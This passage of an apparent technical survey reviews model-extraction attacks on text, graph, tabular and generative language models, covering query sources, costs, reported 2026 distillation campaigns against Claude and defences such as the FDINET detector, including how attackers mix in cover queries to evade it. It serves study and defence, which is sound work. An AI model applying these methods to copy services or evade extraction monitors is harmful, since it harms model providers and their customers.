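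| Sentence pairs, MNLI (392,702) | 85.8 | 59.1 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| Finding answers in a passage, SQuAD (87,599) | 90.6 | 60.6 | 79.1 | 85.8 | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 84.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions, BoolQ (9,427) | 76.1 | – | – | – | 62.1 | 66.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where the F1 score gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the right one.

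A sentiment surrogate trained only on strings like "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection" scored within three points of its victim. At Google's prices, the 1× attacks would have cost about $62 for sentiment and $388 for sentence pairs.

Real data is still much more useful per example. On sentence pairs, 3.9 million Wikipedia queries gave a worse model than 39,270 real pairs with true labels. Wikipedia text beat random words at every query budget, and its lead was largest when queries were few. On sentiment, the lead was almost 14 points at 6,735 queries and about one point at 67,349.

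Surrogates did poorly on the yes-or-no task. Queries made of random words did not produce a usable surrogate. The surrogate trained on the fewest Wikipedia queries did no better than always giving the more common answer, which is correct for 62.1% of the questions. Even 471,350 queries, which cost about $516, raised accuracy only to 72.7%.

Of the four tasks, Wikipedia is most closely related to SQuAD and BoolQ, whose passages come from it. The attacker therefore queried those victims with in-domain passages and nonsense questions. Using SQuAD's own passages instead, with the same sort of questions, raised the share of exactly correct answers only from 77.1% to 78.1%.

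Hard labels lowered accuracy by less than one point on each of the three classification tasks, whereas Atli and colleagues found a drop of 17.5 points on CIFAR-10 with unrelated photographs. The text victims had only two or three classes, which may partly explain the smaller drop.

### Why nonsense text works better than noise images

A string of random words is more like a collage of real objects than a noise image, because each word still has meaning on its own, while a single random pixel has none. The word "terrible", for example, counts towards a negative review whatever words surround it.

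Queries work better when their words also appear about as often as they do in real text. With random passages as long as SQuAD's, Krishna and colleagues got an F1 score of 72.6 when every word was equally likely and 80.7 when words appeared at their Wikipedia frequencies.

The queries also have to draw varied answers from the victim. Noise images don't, since a CIFAR-10 classifier labels most of them as frogs. Sentence pairs can have the same problem. If the two sentences have nothing in common, the victim almost never predicts that one follows from the other, and if the second is a shuffled copy of the first, it nearly always does. Making the second sentence by replacing three words in the first produces a mixture of answers. How the two sentences were related mattered far more to the surrogate's accuracy than whether they made sense. Pairs of real Wikipedia sentences, chosen independently,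 gave a surrogate with 52.0% accuracy, while sequences of random words, each paired with a copy in which three words were replaced, gave 76.3%.

Pre-training probably matters most. Krishna and colleagues also trained QANet, a small question-answering network without language pre-training, on the SQuAD victim's answers. It scored 79.5 with real questions and 58.9 with the Wikipedia queries, a gap of 20.6 points, compared with 4.5 for BERT. XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, reached 89.2 with the same Wikipedia queries, although it was copying a BERT victim. This agrees with the image results, where a pre-trained surrogate needed far fewer queries.

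A victim model's answers to nonsense queries are partly arbitrary, which limits how good the copy can be. Five victim models trained on SQuAD that differed only in their random starting point agreed closely on real test questions (90.4 F1) but much less on Wikipedia queries (53.0) and random ones (41.2). Queries on which the five agreed made better training data.

The attack also relies on a victim that must answer every query. Krishna and colleagues tested a victim that could declare a question unanswerable, and it did so for 97.2% of the random queries. The surrogate trained on those responses scored 26.6 on answerable questions, compared with 82.1 for the victim. A surrogate trained using Wikipedia queries scored 67.6.

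The gradient-based expansion of a seed set doesn't work directly on text, because an attacker can brighten a pixel by 0.1 but can't move a word a tenth of the way towards another. Krishna and colleagues tried a version that swaps whole words, with limited success.

### Graph models

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between them, such as research papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies a node using the features of that node and its neighbours.

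Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, attacked GraphCLIP, a large model that can classify nodes in graphs it has never seen. It describes each node by an embedding, a long list of numbers. A public text model turns a description of each class, such as "a paper about deep learning", into another list of the same length, and the class with the closest list wins. The victim returned the embedding itself, which reveals far more than a soft label. The surrogate learned to reproduce it by minimising

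$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \hat g(v_i)-g(v_i)\right\rVert^2$$

where $g(v_i)$ is the victim's embedding of node $v_i$ and $\hat g(v_i)$ the surrogate's.

The attacker queried with the victim's five training graphs, with partly synthetic versions of them, or with three other public graphs. In the synthetic case, the attacker knew the features of 10% of the nodes (1% in the largest graph) and filled in the missing features by averaging over neighbours. The table gives fidelity averaged over seven test graphs for three surrogates with 1 to 11 million weights, compared with the victim's 128 million.

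| Queries | GPS (11 million weights) | GAT (3 million) | GCN (1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | 85.8% | 83.0% | 80.2% |
| Training graphs with filled-in features | 90.4% | 84.2% | 82.2% |
| Other public graphs | 82.8% | 78.6% | 67.8% |

With the training graphs, the GAT surrogate's average accuracy was 62.0%, against 62.4% for the victim. (The paper's text puts the gap at 0.15 points, but its results table gives 0.44.)

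The attacks used different numbers of queries, so comparing them can't show that filled-in features work better than real ones, though they seem to. The graphs are also only partly synthetic, unlike generated images, because the links and some of the features are real.

The other three public graphs are better described as in-domain than unrelated. Two link products in online shops and one covers academic research, the same two fields that most of the test graphs come from. None of the three is a social network, and all three surrogates lost the most fidelity on Instagram, the only social test graph, with losses of 7 points for GPS, 14 for GAT and 33 for GCN.

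A second, more informative experiment held the number of queries fixed. The test graphs were two networks of computer-science papers and one of Wikipedia articles on computing. The table gives the GAT surrogate's average fidelity.

| Source of queries | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBN-ArXiv (computer science) | 73.2% | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| ArXiv-2023 (computer science) | 58.3% | 66.8% | 76.6% |
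| PubMed (medicine) | 50.9% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| Mixture of the three | 64.3% | 74.6% | 78.3% |

A hundred queries from OGBN-ArXiv gave a more faithful copy of the victim than a thousand from PubMed. The victim had trained on all three sources, so membership in the training set can't explain the differences between them. Membership also mattered little in Xiao and colleagues' test with images.

Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, studied how well an attacker can copy a model with only 10 or 100 hard labels. Their attacker has many nodes from the victim's dataset but can send only a few. The attacker first obtains an encoder, the part of the network that produces embeddings, without querying the victim. The attacker then groups the embeddings into one cluster per query, sends the node nearest the centre of each cluster, and trains a small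 classifier on the returned labels.

How the attacker gets the encoder depends on the setting. If the attacker has the whole graph, including the test nodes, self-supervised training on the unlabelled nodes works well. With ten queries on the Cora citation network, one surrogate reached 39.1% accuracy with ordinary training, 52.7% with a self-supervised encoder and 57.7% with queries chosen by clustering. The victim's accuracy was 83.3%. These results are further evidence that samples never sent to the victim can help.

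If the test nodes are new, an encoder with random weights is enough. It still blends each node's features with those of its neighbours, so similar nodes get similar embeddings.

| Graph | Victim | Whole network trained, random queries | Random encoder, random queries | Random encoder, chosen queries | Data-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 47.0% | 76.9% | 82.5% | 13.6% |
| Computer scientists | 93.9% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% | 24.8% |
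| Physicists | 96.0% | 89.9% | 86.0% | 91.2% | 55.5% |
| Photography products | 93.0% | 81.2% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 24.9% |
| Wikipedia articles | 72.5% | 61.6% | 63.0% | 65.5% | 38.6% |

The data-free attack did badly, as data-free attacks on image classifiers do until they have made many thousands of queries. It normally uses 25,000 query nodes.

Selection rules that had helped with images did worse than random choice on the graph of physicists. K-center reached 77.3% and choosing the most uncertain nodes reached 56.4%, compared with 86.0% for random choice. K-center favours unusual nodes, so it may use most of a small query budget on them. Clustering picks typical nodes instead, which seems a better use of the first hundred queries.

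Podhajski and colleagues write that the leading earlier method needs about 5,000 queries to match their 91% on this graph. Their own results don't support this, since one earlier method reached 90.6% with 100 queries, although it also needed the victim's embeddings.

The attacker in this study always draws on the victim's dataset, so the study can't rank data sources. In a test with altered data, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 88.5% when half of the node features were changed, and to 77.3% when all the links were removed.

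### Tables of personal records

Some services explain their decisions, and an attacker can use the explanations as training data. A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that would have received a different answer. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be the same application with a higher income. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, had the victim return one counterfactual with each prediction. Each counterfactual is an extra labelled example, so 1,000 queries yield 2,000 training records, in pairs that lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

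The main victim predicted whether a person in the US census earned more than $50,000, with 84.70% accuracy. The researchers varied how much the attacker knew about the data.

| Attacker's knowledge of the data | Records sent | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Real records from the same census | 89.02% | 94.22% | 83.68% |
| Partial | Each column drawn separately, at its true frequencies | 86.19% | 92.95% | 83.30% |
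| None | Every value equally likely | 82.30% | 85.06% | 78.58% |

Drawing each column separately can produce implausible records, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, yet with 1,000 queries it lowered fidelity by only about one point. Ignoring how often each value occurs lowered it by another eight points. Word frequencies also helped the random-word attack, even though the word order was meaningless. In both cases, matching the frequencies of individual values or words gave much of the benefit of real data.

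Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that even the attacker with no knowledge beats a traditional attack that uses 8,059 real records without counterfactuals. That baseline had 81.28% fidelity and 76.06% accuracy, but it looks broken. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted this would be about as accurate. Both figures also stay the same whether or not the surrogate shared the victim's architecture, as they would if every surrogate gave the same answer for everyone.

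The victim is 8.6 points more accurate than a constant answer, while the attacker with no knowledge of the data, in the last row of the table, is only 2.5 points more accurate. The differences between the three rows are more reliable than the comparison with the baseline, because all three attackers received counterfactuals.

### Prompts as queries

For a generative language model, the query set is a set of prompts. The victim answers each with text instead of a class, and the surrogate trains to produce the same text. If the answer to prompt $x$ consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the usual loss is

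$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \hat p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A surrogate trained on a language model's answers minimizes the cross-entropy with a hard label for every token, so one answer of 500 tokens supplies 500 labels. Accuracy and fidelity are harder to define for a language model than for a classifier, because two good answers to the same prompt may have few words in common.

Researchers who lack real prompts often expand a small set of hand-written instructions. They show a few of these to a language model and ask it for new ones, discard near-duplicates of earlier instructions, add the rest to the set and repeat the process. The set can grow to tens of thousands of instructions, which the victim then answers.

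The method resembles the seed-set attacks on image classifiers, but it produces much more varied queries, because a language model given a request for a poem can generate a request for a contract. The expanded set can still be unbalanced, with few examples of tasks that the model rarely generates.

### What laboratories report

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and laboratories routinely do it with their own models. In 2026 several of them reported that others were doing it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

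| Company | Exchanges | Subjects of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

These prompts concentrate on a few valuable skills, unlike the broad photograph collections that worked for image classifiers. Anthropic gives an approximate example that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks for conclusions backed by complete reasoning. It received variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times. The companies may have used a model to expand a few seed prompts, but Anthropic doesn't explain how they wrote them.

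DeepSeek's grading prompts asked Claude to score answers instead of writing answers to imitate, and the scores could then guide the training of another model. Other prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that an attacker can reuse a prompt set on a new victim with little extra work.

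The reported scale grew during the year. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered a further accusation in June. By September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new defences had cut data collection by around 90 to 99%.

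OpenAI has made similar accusations. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a February memo to US lawmakers about DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) concerns prompts designed to make its models reveal their protected reasoning, which users don't normally see.

These are the companies' own accounts of what competitors did, although US agencies have made the same general charge. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory that names six companies.

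Even if the figures are all correct, they can't be compared directly with the query counts for image classifiers. An exchange may be a one-line question or part of a long programming session, and the attacker may have trained on only some of the exchanges. The accused companies also train on a lot of other data, so the quality of their models isn't a measure of what Claude's answers added.

The evidence is thinnest on where the prompts came from. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists harvested user exchanges among the methods. If these were real conversations, they would be the closest thing to in-distribution data that such an attacker could have. By analogy with the text and graph results, they should make better queries than model-written prompts, but the campaign figures aren't enough to confirm this.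 A proper test would train three copies of the same surrogate on equal numbers of answers, one each for real conversations, model-written prompts and unrelated text, then compare them on tasks that none of the prompts covered.

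## How data access, query count and cost trade off

Most of the attackers described so far held either plenty of the victim's data or none of it. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who hold only part of the training set. They also asked whether stealing a model costs less than training one. They suspected that many victims are little more useful to an attacker than a labelling oracle, which is any source that labels whatever it receives.

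### A share of the training set

The main image victim model was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy. An attacker who queried it with 5,000 of its training images (10%) got a surrogate with 79.21% accuracy. With 50% of the images, the surrogate reached 92.09%, 3.45 points below the victim.

In the same test on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, accuracy again rose with the attacker's share. A small share is more useful there because text surrogates usually start from a public language model. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a tenth of the real pairs with their true labels scored 81.9%, against 85.8% for the victim.

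Shafran and colleagues then let the attacker add other queries to the real ones within a fixed budget. The added queries improved the surrogate by up to 50% for an attacker who held 1% of the data, but by at most 1.4% for one who held half of it.

The first figure could mean a gain of 50 percentage points or a relative increase of 50%. In another of their results, an attacker who had 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) and also sent photographs of house numbers reached 75.33% accuracy. If the figure is relative, so that other queries can raise accuracy by at most half, the 500 real images alone must have given at least 50.2%. If it is in percentage points, they gave between 25% and about 45%, because a higher starting point would put the best surrogate above the victim.

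Percentage points seem slightly more likely. Oliynyk and colleagues' SimpleNet surrogate, trained from scratch, needed 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to reach 50%. Genç and Jagielski and colleagues reached about 50% with 250 images, but their surrogates were also well above 79.21% by 4,000 images, so their training was probably more effective. On either reading, the attacker with 1% of the data gained at least 25 points from other queries.

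The attacker with half the data had much less to gain, because its surrogate was only 3.45 points behind the victim. An improvement of 1.4 points closed about two fifths of that gap. The improvement was small partly because of this ceiling, so it doesn't show that the extra queries carried no information.

Mixing also seems to beat either source alone when real images are scarce. Truong and colleagues queried a nearly identical victim (95.5% accuracy) with only images of house numbers, and their surrogate reached 66.6%. The 500 real images may therefore have added almost nine points, although the two studies could differ in their training and query counts.

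InverseNet (2021), another mixed method, starts with unrelated photographs. It then uses model inversion, which tries to reconstruct a model's training data from its answers, to make queries closer to the victim's task. *Attackers Can Do Better*, which compares published attacks, reports that InverseNet reached 75.40% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 hard-label queries, against 64.23% for Pal and colleagues' selection method. With soft labels the two were almost level, at 77.80% and 77.29%. Better queries seem to have made up for the information that hard labels leave out.

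### Why unrelated queries can work, and when they fail

Shafran and colleagues use a simple case to explain how an attacker can learn from inputs that look nothing like the victim's data. Suppose the victim separates two classes with a straight line. The line continues past the region where the real data lie, so queries from anywhere can help locate it.

With soft labels and two-dimensional inputs, three queries are enough. If $p$ is the victim's probability for the first class, a linear classifier of the usual kind satisfies

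$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a x_1 + b x_2 + c$$

Suppose the left-hand side is 1 at the point (0, 0), 3 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1). Then $c = 1$, $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, and the boundary is the line $2x_1 - x_2 + 1 = 0$. The attacker has an exact copy without seeing any real examples.

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, and training controls its shape mainly near the training data. Its shape elsewhere results largely from the architecture and training method, so it may be only weakly related to the part that matters to customers.

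Shafran and colleagues altered a victim model so that it answers normally within its own domain and uninformatively everywhere else. The change reduced the model's accuracy somewhat. An attacker who has only unrelated inputs can learn almost nothing from such a model, however many queries they send.

The experiment shows that the success of an attack with unrelated data depends on how the victim behaves outside its domain, which its accuracy on its own task doesn't determine. It is weak evidence about ordinary victims because the researchers built this one to be uninformative. Ordinary image classifiers usually reveal a lot in response to unrelated images. For example, Atli and colleagues copied a traffic-sign classifier using ImageNet photographs, which contain no traffic-sign classes, and the copy reached 94.8% accuracy.

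Some deployed models may behave more like the altered victim. Krishna and colleagues' question-answering model could label a question unanswerable, and it did so for nearly all their random queries, which left the surrogate little to learn from. A service that rejects inputs outside its task would have much the same effect.

The alteration works as a defence only to the extent that the victim can recognise queries from its own domain. Atli and colleagues' filter recognised them almost perfectly for traffic signs but badly for Caltech256, which overlaps with ImageNet. In-domain photographs would get normal answers, and so would most of the generated images that look convincing. Oliynyk and colleagues similarly argue that a query monitor that flagged such images would also flag paying customers.

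Two defences that change about 1% of the victim's hard labels reduced the surrogate's performance by no more than 1% in most cases. To protect the labels of in-domain images, a defender has to give customers wrong answers too, and a loss of accuracy that customers would accept is too small to stop the attack.

### What the victim's labels are worth

Shafran and colleagues found that once the attacker had enough in-distribution data, surrogates trained on soft labels, hard labels and true labels performed equally well. The attacker still has to find that data, and querying the victim then only saves them the labelling, which human annotators could also do.

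In many papers, soft labels beat hard ones. This result probably differs because of the inputs, since hard labels lose the least information on in-domain images.

The result is also almost inevitable for an attacker who holds the victim's training images, because nearly all of the victim's hard labels for those images match the true labels. Fresh images from the same distribution would be a better test, because the victim makes some mistakes on them and is less overconfident.

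A victim model trained on far more data than the attacker holds can also produce better labels than the published ones. This happened in Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, where the victim had been trained on Instagram photographs.

Surrogates with equal accuracy can differ in fidelity. An attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes needs the victim's answers on inputs it gets wrong, and human annotators can't supply those answers.

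### When stealing costs less than labelling

If the attacker needs the same images either way, the choice is between paying for queries and paying people for labels. Let $Q$ be the number of queries, $c$ the price of each and $L$ the price of having people label the training set. Stealing is cheaper when

$$Qc < L \qquad\text{or}\qquad c < \frac{L}{Q}$$

Shafran and colleagues put $L$ at $2,400 for CIFAR-10. They attribute this price to Google, but by their own figures it is Amazon's. At that price, an attack with 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012, and one with 3,000 queries only if each costs less than $0.80. The same formula gives the break-even price per query for other attacks on image classifiers, if the alternative is a labelling job of the same size.

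| Attack | Queries | Break-even price per query |
|---|---|---|
| Example in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* | 3,000 | $0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion pictures, Oliynyk and colleagues | 10,000 | $0.24 |
| ImageNet photographs, Atli and colleagues | 100,000 | $0.024 |
| Unrelated photographs, Copycat CNN (2018) | 3.4 million | $0.0007 |
| Untrained generator, DFME | 20 million | $0.00012 |

Oliynyk and colleagues report that Amazon's image service charged about $0.001 per query in 2023 for the first million queries, and less after that. At a flat $0.001 per query, $2,400 would pay for 2.4 million queries. The first three attacks in the table cost far less than labelling, and the last two cost more.

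The result for the last two could change with the service. Copycat CNN's 3.4 million queries to Microsoft's Emotion API cost $342.07, or about $0.0001 each. At that price, 20 million queries would cost $2,000, slightly less than the labels. The 2022 paper "ES Attack" estimated that its data-free method would cost $360,000 on Amazon's service, 150 times the price of the labels.

The comparison with $2,400 makes weak attacks look better than they should, because a thief who settles for a worse model can also label fewer images. DFME's surrogate was 88.1% accurate. If accuracy rises steadily each time the data doubles, the accuracies for 10% and 50% of the training set suggest that about 15,000 labelled images would match it. Labelling those would cost roughly $700, so DFME would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00004.

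The comparison should also include the cost of collecting data, which favours data-free attacks. If the alternative costs $D$ for the images and $L$ for the labels, a data-free attacker breaks even at a price per query of $c = (L + D)/Q$. At $0.001 per query, DFME's 20 million queries cost $20,000, so they pay off if collecting the images would cost more than $17,600, or about 35 cents for each of 50,000 images. Everyday photographs cost much less, but medical scans could easily cost more. Nobody knows whether DFME would copy a medical-scan classifier as well as it copies a CIFAR-10 classifier, and if it did worse, the comparison would change again.

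### The price of a fixed accuracy

*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries throughout an attack, and comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same fidelity. Reporting only the final result can hide whether a method saves ten queries or millions. Few papers publish enough data to plot a full curve, but several hard-label attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers reached about 80% final accuracy, so their query counts can be roughly compared. The last column of the table uses a flat price of $0.001 per query.

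| Attacker's inputs | Surrogate | Queries | Accuracy | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Pre-trained | 1,000 | 82.31% | $1 |
| CIFAR-10 images | From scratch | 10,000 | 79.55% | $10 |
| CINIC-10 images | Pre-trained | 5,000 | 82.19% | $5 |
| CINIC-10 images | From scratch | 20,000 | 78.40% | $20 |
| Stable Diffusion pictures, selected | Pre-trained | 10,000 | 78.51% | $10 |
| ImageNet photographs, selected | Pre-trained | 30,000 | 83.06% | $30 |
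| Untrained generator (*Dual Student Networks*) | – | 20 million | 78.72% | $20,000 |

*SoK* does not rank extraction methods across papers, because studies often change the precision of the victim's answers, the attacker's extra data, the surrogate's architecture and the query strategy all at once. For the same reason, a factor of two or three between neighbouring rows here means little. But these differences between studies can hardly explain the factor of more than 600 between the last two rows.

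For an attacker copying a model that classifies everyday images, the first six bills are small enough to ignore, so data access matters more for its effect on the best accuracy the attacker can reach and on the chance that the provider notices the attack. Generated pictures worked well up to about 10,000 queries, where Oliynyk and colleagues report higher accuracy and fidelity than earlier attacks that used unrelated photographs. But accuracy with generated pictures was only 78.91% at 20,000 queries, while Jindal and colleagues reached 83.06% with 30,000 queries drawn from unrelated photographs.

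An attacker can also need fewer queries when each answer contains more information. MEGEX is a data-free attack on services that return, with each prediction, a map of how strongly every pixel affected it. In Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison, MEGEX reached 72.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1 million queries, 90.4% after 10 million and 92.3% after 20 million. DFME, which doesn't use such maps, reached 88.1% after 20 million. This comparison is fairer than most because MEGEX's developers reproduced the DFME baseline with closely matched networks and training, as *SoK* points out.

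Queries are harder to count when a service explains its answers, because some explanation methods run the model many times on altered copies of one input. The customer makes a single request, but the provider pays for all the runs, so *SoK* recommends that researchers state whether they count requests or model runs.

### Whether an attacker can save both data and queries

Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker generally needs either in-distribution data or an enormous number of queries. They also find that access to in-distribution data matters more than the method for choosing queries. This agrees with the tests on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 images, where the source of the images made a much larger difference than active learning did.

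The Stable Diffusion attack in *Attackers Can Do Better* looks like a counterexample. The attacker collected no images, sent 10,000 queries (a fifth the size of CIFAR-10's training set) and got a surrogate with 78.51% accuracy.

That surrogate was still 15 points less accurate than its victim. It was about as good as the one Shafran and colleagues trained with 10% of the real training set, and worse than the pre-trained surrogate that Oliynyk and colleagues trained with 1,000 real images. So the attack saves both data and queries only if a mediocre copy is good enough for the attacker.

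The attacker also had prior knowledge from pre-trained models. Stable Diffusion had learned from real photographs, and the surrogate started from ImageNet weights. To give an idea of how much the weights contributed, the table shows how many percentage points more accurate a pre-trained ResNet-18 was than a SimpleNet trained from scratch, with randomly chosen queries to the same victim.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Generated pictures |
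|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 31.9 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| 20,000 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 22.0 |
| 45,000 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

Pre-trained surrogates have the largest advantage over SimpleNet when queries are few and when the query images are generated, as one would expect if public weights supply knowledge that the attacker's own data lacks. Pre-training doesn't account for the whole difference, because SimpleNet is also a smaller and somewhat weaker network. But SimpleNet and the much larger ResNet-34 were less than two points apart when trained from scratch on the full dataset as victims.

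Pre-training could also explain the gap between the two studies. With about 5,000 in-distribution queries, Shafran and colleagues got 79.21% and Oliynyk and colleagues got 89.11%. Oliynyk and colleagues got their result with a pre-trained ResNet-18, while the SimpleNet trained from scratch reached only 72.28% with the same number of queries. If Shafran and colleagues also trained their surrogate from random weights, a ten-point gap is unsurprising.

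Pre-training is probably not the only cause of the ten-point gap. Jagielski and colleagues reached 86.51% with 4,000 queries and ordinary training, and Genç reached 83.93%, both apparently without pre-trained weights. Those surrogates used fewer images than the pre-trained one and came within about five points of it, so a good part of the gap may come from how carefully each group trained its networks.

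Whether the 2025 attack refutes the earlier conclusion depends on what counts as the attacker's data. The knowledge came from real pictures of frogs and trucks, as Shafran and colleagues would expect. But other people collected those pictures, and the attacker downloaded the models trained on them for free. Cost seems the right measure, since the earlier study is about how much an attacker saves by stealing a model. By that measure, the attacker saved on both data acquisition and labeling.

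If public models count as prior knowledge, any attack that succeeds with few queries could be said to have had it, and no result could contradict the claim. A more useful question is which victims' data public models cover. ImageNet weights and Stable Diffusion cover everyday objects well but probably cover rare medical scans badly, so the earlier conclusion is most likely to hold for specialised victims.

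Pal and colleagues' results weaken it further, since they trained their surrogates from scratch. With 30,000 ImageNet photographs and hard labels, their surrogate agreed with a traffic-sign classifier on 86.71% of test images. The attacker had no photographs of traffic signs and used fewer queries than there are images in the usual training set for that task, which has about 39,000. The copy was imperfect, but it shows that an attacker can learn a good deal about some victims without data from their task or a public model.

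### Six attacks on the same victims

Comparisons across papers are unreliable because each group attacks its own victim models. In their work on the defence *FDINET*, however, Yao and colleagues ran six attacks against the same four classifiers. These recognised CIFAR-10 objects (87.73% accuracy), traffic signs (90.99%), an attribute of celebrity faces (93.49%) and skin disease (98.52%).

The Jacobian attack and T-RND expanded a small batch of the victim's training images. Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief drew their queries from another collection, and DFME and DaST (an earlier data-free attack) trained generators to create theirs. The table gives the surrogates' top-3 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the three most likely.

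| Attack | Objects | Traffic signs | Faces | Skin disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian attack | 54.87% | 26.79% | 76.55% | 74.44% |
| T-RND | 62.61% | 21.65% | 76.94% | 69.50% |
| Knockoff Nets | 97.23% | 34.26% | 99.85% | 94.89% |
| ActiveThief | 95.23% | 33.99% | 82.36% | 99.48% |
| DFME | 96.98% | 92.73% | 92.74% | 82.56% |
| DaST | 35.18% | 40.09% | 42.84% | 61.35% |

Top-3 accuracy makes every surrogate look better than it is. Random guessing gives 30% top-3 accuracy with ten classes, so DaST's copy of the CIFAR-10 victim had learned very little. The scores for faces can't be right as described, because Yao and colleagues used CelebA's two gender labels, and any surrogate's top-3 accuracy with two classes would be 100%.

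Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief normally use unrelated photographs, but here they were given in-domain ones. For CIFAR-10, the attacker used CINIC-10, which contains CIFAR-10, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge some overlap. The near-perfect scores on objects are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker without such data could achieve.

In-domain data beat an expanded seed set on all four tasks, though both did badly on traffic signs. The attacker's sign photographs came from a separate Chinese collection, and the surrogates scored only about 34%, far below what other groups got on this task with ImageNet photographs. Correia-Silva and colleagues also found that a poor collection of real traffic signs worked worse than a huge set of unrelated pictures. Photographs of the right kind of object may therefore be poor queries if they differ in style from the victim's or cover its classes badly.

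DFME copied the traffic-sign victim much better than any other attack, but it probably used more queries, because Yao and colleagues followed its original settings, which call for millions. It did much better than DaST even though neither attack uses real data. When an attacker has to generate every query, the method of generating them therefore seems to matter a great deal, which qualifies the claim that data access matters more than the method.

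The choice of data also affects how hard it is to hide an attack. *FDINET* compares the victim's internal representation of each query with those of typical training images, and flags customers whose queries consistently differ too much. With batches of 50 queries to the CIFAR-10 victim, it detected all of the batches from DFME but only about 80% of those from Knockoff Nets. The detector was trained on held-out images from the same collections the attackers used, so it would probably do worse against an unfamiliar collection.

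An attacker can get past the detector by mixing in ordinary queries that add nothing to the surrogate. For 50,000 useful queries to the CIFAR-10 victim, Knockoff Nets needed 77,732 ordinary queries and DFME needed 163,709, which made the attacks 2.6 and 4.3 times as expensive. Yao and colleagues report these overheads as increases of 255% and 427%, but those figures are the new totals as percentages of the original number of queries. If the 4.3 multiple held for all 20 million of DFME's queries, its break-even price would fall from $0.00012 to about $0.00003.

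The attacker in this test also knew the detector's exact threshold and had enough harmless images to send as cover. A data-free attacker is assumed to have no such images and would have to find or generate some that the victim accepts as ordinary. An attacker who could do that would probably get a better surrogate by using those images as the queries.
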